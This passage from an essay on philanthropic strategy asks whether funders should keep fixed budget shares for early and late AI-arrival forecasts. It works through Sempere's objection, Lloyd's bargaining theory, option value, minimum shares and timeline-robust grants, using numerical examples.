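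Disagreements about dates are also settled as the dates pass. If the early bucket is for arrival before 2031 and nothing has happened by 2032, a funder with fixed shares keeps paying for a forecast that everyone knows was wrong. She could redefine "early" as the next five years, but then she has to estimate again how likely arrival is in that period, which fixed shares were meant to avoid.

Karnofsky wrote that choosing between worldviews partly means choosing which sorts of people to identify with, but a funder who can't decide between AI timelines of 2030 and 2045 isn't making that kind of choice. Giving the 2045 view no funding may be a mistake, but it isn't unfair to the people who hold it.

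Philosophers who defend proportional splits for moral disagreements also treat disagreements about facts differently. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a donor who has 60% credence in a moral theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. He thinks she should divide her donations 60 to 40, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant defend the same intuition in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. But Lloyd regards proportional splits under uncertainty about facts as more like a bias, and argues that a response can be irrational for facts and rational for morals. An intuition about moral uncertainty therefore gives little support to buckets for AI timelines, where the disagreement is mostly about facts.

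A defender of fixed shares can answer that timeline disputes are often about method. For example, an economist who distrusts trend lines may object that averaging her forecast with a trend-follower's concedes too much to the trend. This is the best reason to treat a timeline as a worldview. But it is an objection to averaging, so it leads back to imprecise credences and the decision rules that accept them, and those rules change the shares whenever the stakes change.

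### Sempere's objection and the two-year case

Nuño Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) objected to giving each cause a fixed sum every year. Sempere, who worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, was thinking mainly of Open Philanthropy, but he said he had little insight into how it worked and that its scheme was probably more sophisticated.

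His argument starts from the grants that a foundation makes and declines. Suppose it funds a grant that does 10 units of good in the first cause and declines one of the same size that would do 2 units in the second. It must then value 10 units of the first kind of good above 2 of the second. Suppose it also chooses a grant that does 3 units in the second cause over one that would do 5 in the first. Together, these choices imply that it values a unit of the first kind at between 0.2 and 0.6 units of the second. The next year, the first cause has worse opportunities and the second has better ones, but the foundation gives each cause the same amount. If it now funds a grant that does only 4 units in the first cause and declines one that would do 4 in the second, it must value a unit of the first kind at more than one unit of the second, so no single set of values fits both years.

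A foundation might not mind being inconsistent, but the inconsistency also wastes money. Suppose AI-safety work helps only if AI comes early, and work on other risks helps only if it comes late. In year one, another million pounds does 5 units of good in AI safety or 2 in other risks, and in year two the figures are reversed. If the funder moves a million from other risks to AI safety in the first year and a million back in the second, it does 3 more units of good than it would with fixed shares, whether AI comes early or late.

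| Change in good done | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-safety work, if AI comes early | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Other-risk work, if AI comes late | −2 | +5 | +3 |

Each bucket has spent as much over the two years as it would have without the swap, and has done 3 more units of good by its own standard. The swap is therefore a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits some parties and harms none.

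The swap has an expected value of 3p + 3(1 − p) = 3, whatever the probability p that AI arrives early. Maximality allowed the funder to choose any split in a single year, but it rules out constant yearly shares here because the swap is better at every probability. Someone who wants buckets as insurance against being wrong about the date should want the swap too, since she keeps all of the insurance.

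She does need some idea in year one of what year two will be like. If year two turned out the same as year one, neither bucket would gain or lose from the swap. If AI-safety work became even more valuable in year two and the value of other-risk work didn't change, returning the million would leave the AI-safety bucket worse off and the other bucket no better off. Sempere accepts that finding such swaps takes better estimates than funders have, and that in principle the research could cost more than it gains.

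### How many views there are

Equal shares also depend on how the funder divides the views. If she splits the late view into "2040s" and "after 2050", the early view's share falls from a half to a third. If she then splits the early view into "by 2028" and "by 2032", its share returns to a half. In Lloyd's main example of this bias, savers often put more into stocks when their provider lists more stock funds.

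If the funder set shares in proportion to her credences, they wouldn't depend on the count. But she would need to use the probability she distrusts, and the shares would still ignore the stakes. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider ignoring the stakes a serious fault in the proportional rule.

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the fault with a flooding mine in which 10 giraffes are trapped in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. A rescuer has enough bricks to block one shaft fully. She is torn between a theory on which all the animals matter equally, so she should save the canaries, and one on which a canary's life is worth a quarter of a giraffe's, so she should save the giraffes. If she divides the bricks in proportion to her credence in each theory, the water breaks through both half-built walls and every animal dies, which is the worst outcome on both theories. Splitting a budget can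 fail in the same way. If a laboratory-safety agreement and a programme of AI-safety research both need most of the money to achieve anything, giving half to each may achieve nothing on either timeline.

Another way to keep the number of views from affecting how the money is divided is to group people by which grants they would fund. People who expect AI in the 2040s and people who expect it after 2050 may both want to fund pandemic preparedness this year, and so could share one allocation. That works until the available grants change and the two groups want to fund different ones.

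### Trades between buckets

A defender of buckets can accept Sempere's swap and let the people who run the buckets make it. Lloyd's theory allows such trades between moral views. He models each moral theory as an owner who starts with a share of the decision maker's resources equal to her credence in that theory. The owners can then trade with each other or sign contracts about the future.

In one of his cases, a decision maker has 100 units to spend now and another 100 later. She gives half her credence to a theory on which the best project is available only now, and half to a theory on which the best project is available only later. A third project, available at both times, is second best on both theories. If she allots half the money to each theory both times, the outcome scores 750 on each. If she allots all the money to the first theory now and all of it to the second later, the outcome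 scores 1,100 on each.

AI timelines suit this kind of contract unusually well. The manager of an early bucket wants money now, because money that comes after transformative AI is of little use to her. In return, she can offer the late manager much of her later allowance, which by her own forecast is worth almost nothing to her. The late manager expects to receive that money. If transformative AI arrives first, he won't, but in the simple example his grants would have achieved nothing in that case anyway. Two managers trading freely would probably spend heavily on early arrival this year and on other risks in later years, so neither would have a constant yearly share.

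Sempere objects that the terms of such trades would depend on arbitrary things, such as how stubborn each side is. He thinks a funder would probably satisfy her own preferences better by asking herself how much she values each outcome. As a partial answer, Lloyd tentatively suggests that each owner rank all the efficient deals that leave nobody worse off, and that they choose the deal whose lowest ranking from any owner is as high as possible. An owner would then gain nothing by being stubborn. Still, the managers of two timeline buckets work for the same funder and want the same thing, so it's hard to see what they would gain by bargaining that she couldn't get by comparing their grants herself.

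Open Philanthropy proposed a simpler exception, which it called the "outlier opportunities" principle. A funder should take a chance to do a huge and unusual amount of good by one worldview's standards if it means giving up only a modest and ordinary amount by another's. For timelines, this would mean that an exceptional AI-safety grant could draw on money reserved for pandemics. Sempere, who quotes the principle, finds it inelegant and prefers explicit relative values. It also misses smaller gains, probably including the two-year swap, because an advantage of 5 to 2 is hardly an outlier. A funder who applies it has to judge what counts as huge and what counts as modest, which already requires a rough comparison between the buckets.

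Even the starting shares in Lloyd's theory change with the decision maker's current credences, so if her credence in a theory rises from 45% to 70%, its share does too. Past contracts based on old evidence don't bind her either. In another of his cases, two owners make a deal when there is only a 20% chance of a second payment, and the deal assigns about 75 of its 100 units to one owner's preferred use. If the payment comes, Lloyd thinks the decision maker should do what the owners would have agreed to had they known it was coming, which gives that use about 55 units.

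### Reasons that rest on unreliable credences

Buckets may be worth having simply because they save work. Comparing every AI-safety grant with every pandemic grant takes expertise in both fields, which few people have, and the resulting figures may be worthless. Sempere thought such estimates were quite advanced for global health, just beginning for animal welfare and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, which includes most work on AI risk. But he guessed that developing better ones would cost Open Philanthropy less than $10 million. That is at most about a tenth of a percent of a fortune of tens of billions, so even a small improvement in the allocation would repay it.

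But he was assuming that money can buy the missing numbers, and for AI timelines it may not. Taylor and MacAskill worked together on the same framework, yet their estimates of the value of the future in their 2027 scenario differed by a factor of almost five. A funder who has tried and failed to get better estimates may reasonably set round-number shares and review them every few years. She leaves them alone between reviews to save the effort of recalculating, but that effort is small compared with a large change in stakes, such as a doubling in the value of AI-safety work.

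Cotra gave an institutional reason for diversifying on the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2021. *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Eevee, 2021), a forum post announcing the episode, quotes the episode's description of Open Philanthropy's difficulty in taking big ideas seriously without staking everything on philosophical arguments that might be mistaken. Cotra wasn't sure there was a rigorous philosophical case for diversifying. But Open Philanthropy was a large bet on thoughtful, utilitarian-leaning philanthropy, and she didn't want the bet to depend on one very specific idea of what such philanthropy means. So one team tried to be the best utilitarian philosophers they could, and another the best utilitarian economists.

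A foundation could do the same with forecasting, backing one team that trusts trends in AI capability and another that expects slow adoption. But the comparison is limited, because Cotra's two teams had different goals as well as different ways of reasoning, and events were unlikely ever to prove either right. By contrast, the foundation can check the forecasting teams' predictions every year and move money towards the team that does better. Cotra's reason supports employing both forecasting teams, but it doesn't determine how much each should spend.

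Fixed shares can also protect a funder from people who stand to gain by changing her estimate. If the budget follows her credence, as in the square-root example, persuading her to move from 45% to 55% raises AI safety's share from 60% to 77% of the budget. Staff who run an AI-safety programme might sincerely come to believe the higher figure, and staff who work on other risks are tempted to believe the lower one. Conrad (2026), who funds work on alternatives to meat, suspects in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that motivated reasoning keeps some of his fellow grantmakers outside AI from accepting how soon AGI may arrive.

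A guaranteed share removes the reward for exaggeration, but it also gives staff less reason to think about the question. Someone whose programme will get half the money whatever happens can go on denying that AI matters to it. A funder could instead set the shares with a formula, written in advance, that uses outside forecasts such as the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The shares could then still change, and staff would have nobody to lobby. The formula would have the same errors as the panel, including its apparent tendency to underestimate AI progress.

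### Reasons that would hold with perfect credences

Even a funder who knew exactly how likely early arrival was would have reason to keep both kinds of work going, because that probability can change. Karnofsky called this option value. In ten years, his foundation might find that a different worldview looked much stronger, and it would then benefit from already having staff, knowledge and grantees in that area.

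In the example, suppose the funder's credence is exactly 45% this year, and she knows new evidence will move it to 20% or 70% by next year, with equal probability. If both programmes still exist, she can put next year's budget into the better one and do 6.4 or 8.4 units of good, an average of 7.4. If she spent everything on AI safety this year and the other programme closed permanently, she would do 2.4 or 8.4 next year, an average of 5.4. Giving a tenth of this year's budget to other risks would reduce the good she does this year by only 0.1 units. If that is enough to keep the programme open, it raises next year's average by 2.0.

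How much she needs to spend on this depends on what it takes to sustain a programme, which has little to do with the size of her budget. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, supported by one to three others who know enough to give useful feedback, and thought that returns usually diminished rapidly beyond that. A team of that size, with enough grants to keep a field going, might take up a third of a small foundation's spending and a hundredth of a large one's.

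Grantees also need steady money. Under the square-root formula, a fall in the funder's credence from 45% to 20% would cut AI safety's share from 60% to 12%, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates by years and back again within twelve months. No research group could hire if its funding changed that much. This is a good reason to change the shares slowly, as Open Philanthropy planned to do by spreading large cuts over several years, or to promise some of the money for several years and reallocate only the rest. Either way, the funder still moves towards the shares that her current evidence supports.

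Karnofsky's other practical reasons would hold even if a foundation's credences were perfect. A foundation that works on several causes can advise donors who disagree with its best guess, and he thought it would have an easier time recruiting and keeping up morale. He also hoped that ten very different causes would produce at least one clear success, which would help outsiders judge whether the foundation reasons well. Timeline buckets give outsiders little help with this. In the example, exactly one of the two buckets will succeed whichever date is right, so a success is no evidence that the foundation reasoned well.

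### Floors and caps

Most of these reasons justify a minimum share for each kind of work, which a funder can set while otherwise dividing her budget by an integrated rule. A minimum changes the budget only when the rule would give that kind of work less. With two kinds of work, a 20% minimum for other risks also caps AI safety at 80%. Open Philanthropy planned a minimum of around 10% of its capital for conventional, well-evidenced charity, and expected to add money only if the rest of its process gave that kind of charity less.

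The square-root example compares guaranteeing each side at least 20% of the funding with giving each side a fixed half. The losses are relative to the best split at the stated credence.

| Situation | Best share for AI safety | Loss with a 20% floor | Loss with a fixed half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of 20% | 12% | 0.5% | 9% |
| Credence of 45% | 60% | None | 0.5% |
| Credence of 70% | 92% | 1.7% | 13% |
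| Credence of 45%, AI-safety work twice as valuable | 86% | 0.3% | 8% |

The floor loses more value under constant returns. At a credence of 70%, the funder would want to give everything to AI safety, and a 20% floor for other risks loses her 14% of the value, compared with 36% for a fixed half. That loss seems reasonable for sustaining a field if she thinks there is a real chance she will need it, but it gains her nothing if she never expects to change her mind.

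Diminishing returns already provide some of the diversification that a floor would. A contributor to *The train to crazy town*, a forum discussion, wondered whether modelling them properly would give a more principled kind of diversification than worldview buckets do. The model in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* takes that approach for funders who care mainly about people and animals alive today. It divides a single budget between fast and slow interventions, with equally diminishing returns to each, and doesn't fix the two shares in advance. In one of its examples, the chance of human-level AI is 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, and the funder spends more on fast interventions than in an otherwise identical example with longer timelines.

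### Projects that suit both timelines

Sometimes a funder can avoid the choice by finding work that is useful whenever AI arrives. Taylor and MacAskill write in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* that many strategies are beneficial across a range of assumptions about timelines.

Separate buckets can leave such projects unfunded. Suppose a project does 9 units of good per unit of budget if AI comes early and 5 if it comes late. The manager of the early bucket, who puts 70% on early arrival, expects 7.8 from the project and 8.4 from ordinary AI-safety work, so she turns it down. The manager of the late bucket, who puts 20% on early arrival, expects 5.8 from it and 6.4 from work on other risks, so he turns it down too. With half the budget each, they do 6 units of good if AI comes early and 4 if it comes late. If they had put the whole budget into the shared project, they would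 have done 9 or 5. A funder who looked at the whole budget would see this. For any probability of early arrival between 20% and 70%, the shared project would do at most 0.6 units less expected good than the best single use of her money, whereas the best split without it could do 2.4 less.

Lloyd has a starker version with two moral theories. Under each theory, a unit spent on its preferred option is worth 10, a unit spent on the other theory's preferred option is worth −10, and a unit spent on a compromise is worth 9. If the two owners have 50 units each and spend them on their own preferred options, the total is zero under both theories. If they agree to fund the compromise, the total is 900 under both.

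In August 2026 Conrad urged grantmakers outside AI to look for this kind of work. He thought there was at least a 50% chance of transformative AI within one to six years, and that his colleagues in animal welfare and global health weren't acting as if they believed it. He wrote that they should at least make more grants that would still be useful if transformative AI came soon. For instance, if AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, regulation may become the obstacle, so funding policy work would look better than funding laboratories. He compared his colleagues to philanthropists in global health and climate who, by his account, faced a roughly even chance of a Trump victory in 2024 and mostly hadn't prepared for what followed.

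Conrad also recommended a different kind of grant, which might do 10 or 100 times as much good as a grantmaker's usual standard if transformative AI comes soon. This is a bet on early arrival, but it doesn't require a precise date. If the grant does ten times as much good as an ordinary one when AI arrives within five years, and nothing otherwise, it is the better choice whenever the chance of arrival is above 10%. At a hundred times, the threshold is 1%. Ord's 1 in 5 chance is above both thresholds, so someone with his long timeline and someone with Kokotajlo's short one should both make the grant, and neither needs a reserved share to do it. But the multiplier is only Conrad's rough guess. He says that he wrote the post quickly and is about 70% confident in some version of its thesis.

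A commenter called Dicentra found it strange to move so far towards short timelines without asking whether to leave and work on AI itself. Conrad agreed that he and others should consider it. He thought most grantmakers would stay in their own fields, partly because their experience counts for more there, and he admitted that his advice might still be a form of denial.
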